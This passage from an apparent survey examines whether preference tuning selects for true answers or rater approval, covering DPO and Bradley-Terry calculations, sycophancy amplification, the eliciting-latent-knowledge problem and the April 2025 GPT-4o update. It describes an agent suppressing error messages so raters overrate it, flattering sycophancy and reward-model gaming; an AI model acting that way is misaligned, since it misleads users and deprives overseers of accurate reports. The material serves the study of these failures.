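- The system must produce outputs with a descriptive function.
- The agents with which it interacts must be able to sanction it.

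Butlin and Viebahn's condition about sanctions reflects their view of assertion as a social practice governed by norms. Someone who confidently gives a visitor false directions, for example, may face blame or lose the visitor's trust. They argue that a model with only pre-training does not meet the condition about description. Fine-tuning for correctness, or for "groundedness" (roughly, support from a source), may give its outputs a descriptive function. But they hold that such a model still cannot assert anything, because people cannot sanction it in the required way.

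Adjusting a system's parameters is different from holding a speaker responsible, so a rater's low mark is not a sanction, even though it makes the model less likely to repeat an answer. A user whom the model later misleads usually can't adjust its parameters or hold it responsible, but may be able to hold someone else responsible. Butlin and Viebahn note that AI systems can generate proxy assertions on behalf of people. If a tourist office put a chat model on its website and the model told visitors that Sydney was the capital of Australia, the visitors could complain to the office.

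Something can therefore refer without describing, or describe without asserting. A label on a map refers to Canberra without describing it, and a thermostat's display describes a room but asserts nothing, because no one can sanction the thermostat. Similarly, the names in a pre-trained model's output might refer before any of that output has the function of describing, and tuning might add that function without making the model able to assert anything.

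The choice between truth and approval matters more for describing than for referring, because it may affect which descriptive function tuning gives a sentence without affecting which city "Canberra" names.

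## Formal results on what training against rater judgements selects

Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument requires preference tuning to select for accurate answers, while the opposing view is that it selects for answers raters believe. In simplified cases we can calculate which answers tuning favours and how strongly. The calculations start from the RLHF objective, which is the average reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting from the starting model.

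### The odds of a true answer after tuning

The derivation of DPO began from the exact solution to this objective, which makes each answer's probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/β). An appendix to *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO, proves this in a few lines. For a prompt x, the objective is the average, over the model's own answers y, of:

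r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))

Let π* be the distribution we expect to be best, π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for r and substituting the result turns the objective into:

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

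Now suppose a model has only two possible answers to the question about Australia's capital, "Canberra" and "Sydney". When we divide one tuned probability by the other, Z(x) cancels and only the difference between the two rewards matters. If the reward model fits the raters' comparisons exactly, the Bradley-Terry formula makes that difference log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of comparisons that "Canberra" wins. So:

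tuned odds of the true answer = starting odds × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

Suppose the model starts by answering "Canberra" 80% of the time, odds of 4 to 1, and "Canberra" wins 40% of the comparisons. Then p/(1 − p) is 2/3. At β = 0.1, we raise 2/3 to the tenth power, which gives about 0.017, and multiply by the starting odds of 4. The new odds are about 0.07, so the model now gives the true answer 6.5% of the time.

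| Share of comparisons "Canberra" wins | True answers at β = 1 | At β = 0.5 | At β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 73% | 64% | 6.5% |
| 50% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 60% | 86% | 90% | 99.6% |

The same procedure can therefore make a model more or less accurate, depending on the raters. For example, a developer could start with a model that names the capitals of Australia and Canada correctly 80% of the time each, and tune it on both questions with β = 0.1. If 40% of comparisons favour "Canberra" and 60% favour "Ottawa", the tuned model will almost always get Australia's capital wrong and Canada's right.

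A low β also turns a slight preference among raters into a strong one in the model. If "Canberra" wins 49% of comparisons, tuning at β = 0.1 lowers the share of true answers to 73%, the same result as if it won 40% and β were 1. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) attributes a bias of standard RLHF to the KL penalty and calls the extreme case preference collapse.

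These figures depend on three assumptions. The reward model must match the raters' choices exactly, which in practice would take unlimited comparisons. Training must reach the best possible distribution for each prompt separately, but a real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so tuning it on one question can change its answers to others. The starting model must already give both answers some probability, because training multiplies that probability and cannot raise it from zero.

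### Many possible answers and the growth of sycophancy

Real models can word an answer in countless ways. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, extend the analysis to any number of answers. They consider prompts that convey a false belief of the user's, such as "I think the capital of Australia is Sydney, but I'm not sure", and sort the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that don't. Their first theorem gives the change in the rate of agreement:

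change in agreement = Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / Z

A is 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for any other, and Cov is the covariance over the starting model's answers. (Shapira and colleagues' β is the inverse of the β used here.) Agreement rises exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher among agreeing answers than among correcting ones. The size of the shift also depends on how much the starting model's answers varied between agreeing and not agreeing. If it almost never agreed with the user's mistake, tuning of moderate strength has little agreement to amplify.

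With two possible answers, β affects only the size of the change, but with many it can also affect the direction. Suppose a model starts by agreeing with the user half the time, and every answer that corrects the user has a reward of 1. Of the agreeing answers, 99% have a reward of 0, and the other 1% are unusually charming and have a reward of 3. Light tuning, at β = 1, reduces agreement from 50% to about 30%. Heavier tuning, at β = 0.25, increases it to about 97%, because the exponential gives the few charming answers much more weight. A developer who tested only the lightly tuned model could therefore wrongly conclude that heavier tuning would also reduce agreement.

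When tuning is light, the average rewards determine the direction of change. Shapira and colleagues trace these averages back to the raters' choices. For each pair of an agreeing answer and a correcting answer, they consider the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices, the reward favours agreement on average exactly when the average of these log-odds over all pairs is positive.

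Light tuning can make a model less sycophantic even when raters slightly prefer the agreeing answer in most pairs. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where that answer is absurd. The log-odds of preferring the agreeing answer are about 0.2 in each of the nine pairs and −4.6 in the tenth. The average is negative, so light tuning would reduce sycophancy.

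Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. A rater may find an agreeing answer more supportive even though she doesn't share the user's belief (approval from liking), or she may share the misconception herself (approval from belief). The two lead to different contents on the approval reading, but both raise the same log-odds, so we can't tell from the amount of sycophancy which is responsible. They also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Separating the two roles would be a useful test, because it should reduce approval from belief more than approval from liking.

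They also checked how often real reward models favour agreement. They added a user's mistake to each of a set of factual questions, sampled 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the endorsing answers had the higher average score. They then drew several answers at a time from a language model and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers drawn grew, agreement rose on the prompts where the reward favoured it and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

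The proposed remedy subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for answers that agree with the user, just enough to stop agreement from rising above its starting level. In the two-answer example with p = 0.4, taking about 0.4 off the reward for "Sydney" would keep the model at 80% true answers for any β. But the penalty applies only when the user's belief is false, so somebody has to know that Sydney is not the capital, and that knowledge has to enter the reward separately from the raters' preferences.

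### When raters see only part of what happened

A rater who wants accurate answers and chooses sensibly can still reward the wrong behaviour if she lacks information. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses this for models that act on a computer while the rater sees only a log of the results. An episode s is everything that happened, and its return G(s) is how good it really was by the rater's own standards. She sees an observation, forms a belief about which episodes might have produced it, and averages their returns. This average, G_obs(s), is the return she believes the model obtained.

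The rater then makes Bradley-Terry choices using her estimates. If the same events always produce the same observation, standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns G_obs up to a constant. Lang and colleagues write J_obs for a model's average G_obs and J for its average G. Their analysis has no KL penalty, so training selects the model with the highest J_obs, whereas the model with the highest J would serve the rater best.

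To describe how the two can differ, they define an overestimation error, the average amount by which the rater thinks episodes went better than they did, and an underestimation error for the opposite case. They compare a model with some reference model and define two failures:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the model has a larger overestimation error than the reference and a higher J_obs.
- **Overjustification:** the model has a smaller underestimation error than the reference and a lower J.

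Overjustification can do harm even though it leaves the rater better informed. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who has an hour a week with an adviser. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the time on what to do next. Going through the work in detail for the full hour would impress the adviser more but leave no time to discuss the next steps.

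Their theorem compares a model that is best by J_obs but not by J with one that is best by J but not by J_obs. If observations are deterministic, the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the second. This follows because J_obs minus J equals a model's overestimation error minus its underestimation error. The first model has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so it has the larger difference. Therefore, either its overestimation error is larger, which is deceptive inflation, or its underestimation error is smaller, which is overjustification.

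In one small example, an agent has to install the drivers for an Nvidia graphics chip and then CUDA, the software that lets programs use the chip for general computation. Installing the drivers is worth 1. Installing CUDA as well adds 10, while a failed attempt subtracts 5. The agent can add an instruction that keeps error messages out of the log, and concealing a failure this way subtracts 1 more. Suppose the attempt succeeds half the time. When the log mentions only the drivers, the rater thinks the agent is equally likely to have stopped there, for a total of 1, or to have concealed a failure, for a total of −5. She therefore values the episode at the average, −2.

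| Outcome after the drivers are installed | True return | Return the rater believes the agent obtained |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA fails and the log shows the error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA fails and the log omits the error | −5 | −2 |

An agent that logs errors has a true average of 3.5, and the rater also values it at 3.5. An agent that suppresses them has a true average of only 3, but the rater values it at 4.5, so RLHF selects it, which is an instance of deceptive inflation. The rater is already quite suspicious, but RLHF would select the agent that logs errors only if she were more than five-sixths sure that a log from the other agent concealed a failure.

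If the rater reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaved, J_obs would equal J and the problem would disappear, but Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic. They extend the theorem to DPO, which fits the same choices. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) reports that further training for task success made agents more deceptive when they could take useful actions that raters didn't see.

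The Australia question has the same structure if we treat the capital's location as hidden from the rater. Let a true answer be worth 1 and a false one 0. A rater who is certain that the capital is Sydney believes that "Sydney" is worth 1 and "Canberra" is worth 0, so training selects "Sydney". The model then meets the definition of deceptive inflation, although it only repeats what she already thought, because the definition concerns errors in her estimates and doesn't require any intent to deceive.

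In this framework, the rater wants accuracy rather than flattery, but training still maximises the return she believes the model obtained. This weakens the argument that tuning must select for truth because raters want truth, which is one defence of the world-directed reading.

### Recovering what raters value from what they believe

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) works out when a developer who knows what raters believe could, in principle, correct for those beliefs. It describes each episode by its features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or has a security flaw. The rater attaches a fixed value to each feature. An episode's true return is the sum of these values, each multiplied by how strongly the feature is present. Her feedback is the same sum, but with the strengths she believes are present. The developer knows the features,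 their true strengths and her beliefs about them, and has to work out the values.

Suppose a rater scores blocks of code and never notices a security flaw, although one valid block contains one. Her scores are then compatible with any value for security flaws, so the developer could infer a reward that encourages them. Lang and Forré use "ambiguity" for the part of the return that her scores leave undetermined, and they call the model of her beliefs "complete" when there is no ambiguity.

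She might then score another valid block that has the same flaw, and notice it this time. If she gives this block −3, and gave the first block 1 because she thought it was valid and safe, the flaw must lower her score by 4. A developer who knows she missed the flaw in the first block can conclude that it deserved −3 too, so her mistake does no harm.

Their main theorem generalises this. The true return can be recovered if the true feature strengths of every possible episode are a weighted sum of the strengths that raters believed they saw in the episodes they judged. This condition can hold even when raters make many mistakes, and it can fail when they make none if they were never shown an episode with the relevant feature.

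Suppose raters believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A developer who knew this could treat their approval of "Sydney" as evidence that they wanted a true answer, and reward "Canberra" instead, much as we can correct a thermometer whose bias we know. This supports the idea that a rater's mark can measure something beyond approval. But standard RLHF makes no such correction, so on a theory based on selection history, the developer's ability to infer the raters' values would not change what the tuned model's states were selected for.

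The correction also requires a great deal of knowledge. Lang and Forré accept that nobody can specify human beliefs exactly. They show that a broader belief model is enough if it is complete and can represent every pair of values and feedback that the true one can. They suggest building such a model from the internal features of a large AI model, but call this proposal preliminary. For most of the paper, they also assume that raters can state their estimates as numbers.

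Another assumption is that raters have stable values to recover. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' responses often express no genuine preference, and that people may form one on the spot, influenced by how the question is framed. This is more worrying for contested moral questions than for factual ones such as naming a country's capital, where a rater who wants the truth at least has a definite standard.

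### Translators and simulators

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, raises a related problem about what a model learns when raters make no mistakes. It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a planned series of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond and feed the camera a false picture. To predict that picture correctly, the predictor has to account for the tampering, so information about the theft is somewhere in its internal states.

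The developers want that information, so they add a reporter, a component that uses the predictor's internal states to answer questions in plain language. They train it on cases simple enough for people to be confident of the answers. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce:

- The **direct translator** converts the predictor's own picture of the situation into human terms and answers from that.
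- The **human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from the video and the planned actions, and gives that answer.

| What happens to the diamond | What the video shows | Translator's answer to "Is the diamond there?" | Simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays in place | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | The diamond | No | Yes |

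The training data include only cases like the first two, because people can't label the third reliably. The reporters give the same answers on those cases, so they have the same training loss, and training has no basis for selecting one over the other. More data of the same kind wouldn't help. If both reporters predict every label with certainty, the odds between them stay the same however many labels are added.

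Training also favours the simulator when raters are fooled into mislabelling a case, because the simulator reproduces their label and the translator doesn't. Christiano and colleagues point out that the simulator is in some sense the correct way to produce the labels, since people produced them.

Christiano and colleagues claim only that nothing in the training data rules out the simulator, not that training would find it. The outcome would depend on something else, such as which reporter is simpler for the network to learn. It isn't obvious which is simpler, because a translator needs a way of converting the predictor's concepts into ours, while a simulator needs a model of how people reason.

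The Alignment Research Center's first technical report describes this conversion as the core difficulty. A person thinks about whether the diamond is in the vault, but the predictor might only keep track of what is at each point in space. The conversion is then easy, because the reporter can search the points inside the vault. If a network's contents are alien in Coelho Mollo and Millière's sense, the conversion could be much harder, which would give the simulator an advantage.

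Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to favour the translator by rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among answers a person would find plausible. Its answers vary a great deal without conveying anything the predictor has inferred.

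In a chat model, pre-training could supply the predictor and preference tuning could shape the reporter. Training on questions about capitals that raters know well would then not determine whether the tuned model reports the actual capital or what people believe it to be. Even a simulator, which reports what people believe, would have an accurate predictor behind it, so a chat model that said "Sydney" could still contain the information that Australia's capital is Canberra.

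### From selected behaviour to content

All these results concern which behaviour training selects. The formula for the tuned odds gives a probability for each answer but does not describe how a network produces it. A machine that looked up each question in a long table and picked an answer with the right probability would satisfy the formula, and few people would say the table has beliefs about Australia or about raters. Two networks with identical probabilities could also produce them differently, one by tracking which cities are capitals and the other by tracking raters' opinions.

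A model also need not represent what its training maximises. Natural selection favours frogs that leave more offspring, but nobody thinks the state that makes a frog snap is about offspring. Likewise, RLHF maximises J_obs, but a tuned model need not represent J_obs or approval of any kind. We need a theory of content to say how a state's content depends on what made it useful.

When "Canberra" wins 60% of comparisons and the share of true answers rises from 80% to 99.6%, Coelho Mollo and Millière could say that tuning strengthened a state because that state carried information about capitals. Their critics could say that the 60% is only how often raters preferred the answer, and that the raters' beliefs explain the preference. The formula takes the 60% as given, so it doesn't show which explanation is right. Dokic and Engel, who give history only a secondary role, would attach less weight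 to the calculation.

The calculations restrict what a defender of each theory can say. In the two-answer case, tuning leaves the odds unchanged when raters are evenly split, so it can't have given a state the function of producing either answer. When "Canberra" wins only 40% of comparisons, tuning makes the true answer less likely, so a defender of a theory based on selection history can't cite that tuning to explain why a state tracks the capital. They would have to appeal to pre-training or to other questions on which the same state helped the model give true answers that raters approved.

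## Observational studies of raters, reward models and deployed chat models

The formula for the tuned odds takes as given the share of comparisons that a true answer wins. That share depends on what developers ask raters to reward and on how many errors the raters notice. In RLHF, the reward model can add more errors. Developers have published some of their instructions and results, and other researchers have tested raters and reward models directly.

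### What developers asked raters to reward

Coelho Mollo and Millière assume that accuracy is one of the norms by which people rank answers. The instructions for two early chat models support this assumption, although accuracy did not come first in either.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected the comparisons for InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and every pair in a ranking counted as a comparison. For the training data, OpenAI told them to prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about".

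The evaluation instructions give the example of a user who asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail. A truthful answer should reject the premise, and "It's not totally clear" would be misleading. Even in the evaluations, raters could prefer a slightly less truthful answer if it was much more helpful and little was at stake.

The change in priorities between the training and evaluation instructions matters because which set counts depends on the theory of content. On a theory based on selection history, only the training instructions count, and they rank truthfulness below helpfulness. If functions come from what people design a system to do, the evaluation instructions are better evidence because they record what OpenAI wanted from the finished model.

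Many of the comparisons had little to do with facts. Open questions, such as who built the Statue of Liberty, made up about 12% of the prompts from OpenAI's customers. Requests to generate text, including stories and advertisements, made up 46%. A rater's choice between two stories about a bear at the beach does not reward the model for tracking anything about real bears. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim to subjects on which tuning emphasised accuracy, which may exclude many subjects for InstructGPT.

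Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a different procedure at Anthropic. Crowdworkers held their own conversations with a model and chose the more "helpful and honest" of two responses at each turn. Anthropic told them that lying isn't helpful. In a page of more detailed instructions, it asked them to check specific claims and warned that the assistant, which had no internet access, would often make up websites. It gave the example of the assistant saying that a flight from Dallas to Atlanta will cost $317, and called this a terrible response because the assistant couldn't know the price.

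The instructions specifically warned crowdworkers about invented websites, but Bai and colleagues report that the crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work. Bai and colleagues did not expect them to do much fact-checking, but a dead link is one of the easiest falsehoods to catch, since the rater only has to click on it. Training still rewarded some invented websites, so an instruction to reward honesty is weak evidence that training selected for true answers.

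OpenAI screened applicants mainly for how well they recognised and handled sensitive content, though it also compared their rankings with those of its researchers. Anthropic assessed its crowdworkers' writing, on the theory that people who wrote well would also judge well. Neither company seems to have chosen its raters mainly for their knowledge. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and Anthropic's crowdworkers agreed with its researchers about 63% of the time. Random choices would agree 50% of the time. We can't read these figures as error rates, because two people who know all the facts can still disagree about which of two poems is better.

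InstructGPT's contractors usually judged answers to prompts from customers, while Anthropic's crowdworkers judged answers to their own prompts. If Shapira and colleagues are right that raters favour agreement more when they also wrote the prompt, Anthropic's procedure carried the greater risk of sycophancy. But the projects used different models, raters and instructions, so comparing their results would not test the conjecture.

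### Confident answers and unnoticed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, investigated what raters' overall scores depend on. They collected 900 texts, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, from four language models and human-written references. One group of crowdworkers checked each text for ten kinds of error. A separate group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

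A regression then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the user's request lowered it by much less. But the regression relies on crowdworkers to identify which texts contain errors. If they miss many, some texts counted as accurate will contain errors, and the estimate may understate how much raters object to a factual error they notice.

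The crowdworkers also had trouble judging truth separately from quality. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them a response that a model had written for a different prompt. Changing the prompt makes a response irrelevant, but it does not make its statements less true. The crowdworkers correctly marked these responses as less relevant, but they also marked them as containing more factual errors. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall impression first and let it influence their answers to more specific questions. If so, disliking an answer can lead a rater to believe it is false.

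A second study tested whether tone has a similar effect. Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to sound cautious or authoritative, or to use simple or complex language, and collected 1,500 more responses. Crowdworkers checked the responses for errors and were told to verify facts using Wikipedia or Google. Hosking and colleagues checked 300 of the responses themselves to estimate the true error rate. The table gives the percentage of responses with factual errors, excluding refusals.

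| Tone of the response | Error rate according to crowdworkers | Error rate according to Hosking and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative responses contained the most errors by the researchers' count and the fewest by the crowdworkers' count. Cautious responses tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong, which may explain part of the difference in the last column. The researchers' figures are rough, because 300 responses, if spread evenly, would give only 60 for each of the five kinds of instruction, and because the researchers knew what hypothesis they were testing. But chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

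These figures can be used in the formula for the tuned odds if we assume that a rater who notices an error always picks the true answer and one who doesn't picks at random. The crowdworkers' error rate divided by the researchers' is a rough estimate of the chance that a rater notices an error, which is 57% for cautious answers and 9% for authoritative ones. True answers would then win about 78% of comparisons between cautious answers and 54% between authoritative ones. If a model gives true answers 80% of the time before tuning, tuning at β = 1 would raise this to 94% for cautious answers but only 83% for authoritative ones.

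Errors that raters miss therefore weaken selection for truth but don't reverse it. True answers would become less likely only if raters preferred the false answer more than half the time, as they may have done with some of the invented web addresses.

The effect of tone also complicates the approval reading. A content like "raters believe that Canberra is the capital" assumes that raters have a view before they read the answer, but on many questions they have none, and the answer itself persuades them. Someone who has never thought about Australia's capital may believe "Sydney" if the model says it confidently enough, and then approve of the answer because it was convincing. So for unfamiliar questions, "raters will find this convincing" may be a better candidate for the content than any belief they already held. Unlike a prior belief, it depends partly on how the model words its answer.

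Across the responses, assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores. Hosking and colleagues point out that assertiveness could raise the scores, but people may also perceive a good answer as more assertive. They also found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same rated quality. They call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, but it is weak because the two models differ in many other ways and Hosking's co-authors, Blunsom and Bartolo, worked at Cohere.

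Raters' approval also depends on how developers question them. Overall scores from crowdworkers who looked for errors first followed the errors more closely than scores from those who gave only a score. A developer could therefore make approval depend more on accuracy by asking raters to check the facts before choosing. Hosking and colleagues also suggest using a trained pool of raters or combining several people's judgements.

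### Reward models and elaborate answers

A reward model can be more reliable than the people whose choices it learns from. Bai and colleagues found that, on about 320 pairs of responses, their largest reward model agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, possibly because the model averages over many people, so their individual mistakes cancel out. Averaging cannot remove a misconception or a taste that most raters share.

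The same reward model chose correctly on 86% of a set of comparisons that researchers had written to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It was confidently wrong on three. In each of these, one response admitted that it didn't know, and the other was well written but misleading. The worst case was a question about how American presidential elections work. The reward model strongly preferred a detailed answer which claimed that there are 270 electors in all and that a candidate needs at least 250 of their votes. (There are 538 electors, and a candidate needs 270.)

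The reward model had learned only from model-written text, and people wrote both of those responses, so it may have been unusually likely to misjudge them. The case also fits Hosking and colleagues' finding that refusals lowered raters' scores more than any other fault. A reward model that learns to penalise "I don't know" will score a confident guess above an honest admission of ignorance, even if it does not reward falsehood itself.

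Bai and colleagues ran another test that helps distinguish the reward model's score from raters' approval. They split the comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, trained a chat model against the first reward model and scored its answers with both. The two reward models gave similar scores for roughly the first 150,000 training samples, after which the first gave higher scores than the second. Since both halves came from the same pool of raters, the gap probably came from peculiarities of the first reward model unrelated to what raters liked.

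Early in this training run, it would therefore have been hard to tell apart two of the four rival contents for a state, "raters will like this answer" and "the reward model will score this answer highly". Later, the run rewarded high scores that did not reflect raters' preferences. A theory that ties content to whatever training rewarded might have to assign different contents depending on when training stopped.

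*RM-Bench* (2024) tested nearly 40 reward models for sensitivity to style. *AdaJudge* (2026), a later paper on reward modelling, describes the design. The benchmark has about 1,330 prompts covering chat, code, mathematics and safety. Each prompt has a better and a worse response, both written in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing every version of the better response with every version of the worse one gives nine comparisons per prompt. Three are easy because the better response has the more elaborate style, three match in style, and three are hard because the worse response is more elaborate.

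If the better response is "Canberra" and the worse one is a page about Sydney with headings and a list, the comparison is hard. A reward model that scored responses only on content would do equally well on all three kinds of comparison, while one that scored them only on elaborate style would get every easy comparison right and every hard one wrong.

*RM-Bench* found that even the best reward models struggled to do better than chance when style was misleading. A reward model can score about 50% on these hard comparisons without guessing, if its preference for elaborate answers is about as strong as its preference for correct ones. Such a model can still recognise the better response when the styles match.

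Some of this bias could come from raters, who may like headings and lists, and some from the reward models themselves, because length and formatting are easier to detect than a subtle mistake. *RM-Bench* reports that models trained with DPO did better than conventional reward models, which suggests that the training method matters, although the models may also have learned from different comparisons. On the approval reading, a list is a success if raters like it, but if only the reward model scores it highly, it is a success only by the standard of the score.

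A reward model could be biased towards style without being biased towards agreement, or vice versa. On most prompts, the reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested favoured responses that corrected the user's mistake.

### Reward signals beyond human comparisons

Human comparisons are now only one of several sources of reward. In 2022, Bai and colleagues doubted that such comparisons were the best way to make a model honest, and noted that many sources of truth do not depend on human judgement. Later that year, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* still used human comparisons to train the model to be helpful, but used an AI model's judgements about harmlessness. Developers now also use the AI judges and checking programs that Lambert describes.

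OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually direct account of how a company trained a widely used chat model. OpenAI fine-tunes a pre-trained model on ideal responses that people or existing models have written, then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals. The signals it lists include:

- whether answers are correct
- whether they are helpful
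- whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave
- whether they are safe
- whether users like them

Correctness and users' approval are separate items on this list, so each could affect the reward in this training without the other. The model's success was a weighted mixture that included both, and OpenAI says the relative weights shape the resulting behaviour. The post doesn't give the weights or explain how OpenAI decides whether an answer is correct.

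How answers are checked matters for the choice between the two readings. If a program runs some code or compares an answer with a reliable reference work, the facts can affect the reward without passing through a rater's beliefs about that answer. Someone still has to choose the reference work, but a rater's mistaken belief about Australia's capital would no longer prevent "Canberra" from being rewarded. This is much closer to the case that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe, in which judges rank answers only by truth. Preference tuning may then explain less of whatever content about capitals the finished model has.

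An AI judge that relies on its training would not have the same effect. If it has learned the common misconception that Sydney is Australia's capital, it will reward that answer just as a mistaken rater would. The approval reading would then have to be about the judge's opinions, or whatever it has in place of them.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, and OpenAI says it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt, which reduced some of the effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

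OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the model had become "overly supportive but disingenuous" because the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully allowed for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A longer post on 2 May said that the update had, among other changes, introduced an extra reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that users' feedback can favour agreeable answers.

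OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it, and the tests gave conflicting results:

- **Offline evaluations**, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. None of those that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- **User trials**, in which a small number of users received the new model, suggested that people liked it.
- **Expert testers** inside the company had not specifically reported sycophancy. Some of them said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style.

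OpenAI released the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later called the decision wrong. The newsletter Interconnects estimates that a company checks roughly a hundred or more signals before such a release. It also notes that OpenAI's testers had sensed a problem that the other checks missed.

The user trial could not independently check the new reward signal because it measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to training. A model that had learned to win approval at the expense of honesty would probably do well in the trial. Similarly, if the mistaken rater in the Sydney example marked the tuned model's answer, the result would only confirm that training had worked.

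This case supports the claim that adding users' approval to the reward can make a model more sycophantic, but it does not isolate the cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change might have contributed, although each had seemed beneficial when examined individually.

A ChatGPT user who presses the thumbs-up button is reacting to an answer about her own question, plan or feelings, whereas InstructGPT's raters compared several answers, usually to someone else's question. If a user asks whether to quit her job immediately and the model praises her courage, she may press thumbs-up before she knows how the decision will turn out. She may do so because she thinks the advice is good or because she enjoys the praise, and the button records the same thing in either case.

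The withdrawal is also a form of selection, and on Nicholas Shea's theory this kind of selection could help to stabilise accuracy. OpenAI kept the earlier GPT-4o in use partly because it was less sycophantic than its replacement, which gives some support to the idea that chat models persist for reasons other than immediate approval. But OpenAI withdrew the update because of its general manner, and did not say in its posts that the update had become less accurate about matters such as capital cities. A single withdrawal is also very little history to support a claim about the function of a state inside the model.

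### Biased feedback and the content of a model's states

A bias towards confident or elaborate answers need not affect which facts a model's states track. Suppose raters add 2 to the reward of any confident answer and 1 to the reward of any true one. If the question is what the capital of Australia is, a confident "Canberra" gets 3 and a confident "Sydney" gets 2. Only the gap between rewards matters, so the bonus for confidence cancels out and the true answer keeps its advantage. Tuning could make the model sound more confident and also strengthen a state that tracks capitals.

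The bias does harm when a false answer sounds more confident than a true one. If the model doesn't know the capital of some country, an honest admission of ignorance scores 1 and a confident wrong answer scores 2. The reward model made this kind of mistake about presidential elections. Hosking and colleagues found that a confident tone also makes errors harder to notice, so the advantage of a true answer over a false one may be less than 1 when both sound confident.

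Even where feedback clearly rewards something other than truth, the model need not represent approval. The GPT-4o update might have taught the model to estimate what each user wanted to hear, which would require a state that carried information about the user. It might instead have taught the model a general habit of praising people, which would not require representing who likes praise. Either would earn more thumbs-up from users who enjoy praise.

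These two explanations predict different behaviour towards a user who makes clear she dislikes flattery. A model that estimated her wishes would stop praising her, while a model with only the habit would be more likely to continue. OpenAI's posts describe the model's overall tendency, so they don't show which explanation is right. Even a model that stopped might only be following her instruction.

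Ouyang and colleagues wanted to measure whether InstructGPT was honest, which depends on whether its answers match what it believes. They saw no way to find out what it believed, so they measured whether its statements were true instead. InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 on this measure, but a true statement could come from an internal state that represents the world or from one that represents what people will accept.

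## Experiments that separate rater approval from correctness

Raters usually approve of accurate answers. If a chat model becomes both more accurate and more popular with raters during preference tuning, we can't tell from that alone whether the tuning selected for accuracy or approval. Researchers have tried to separate the two by changing what the training rewards, or by measuring accuracy without relying on the raters.

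### InstructGPT's gains in accuracy

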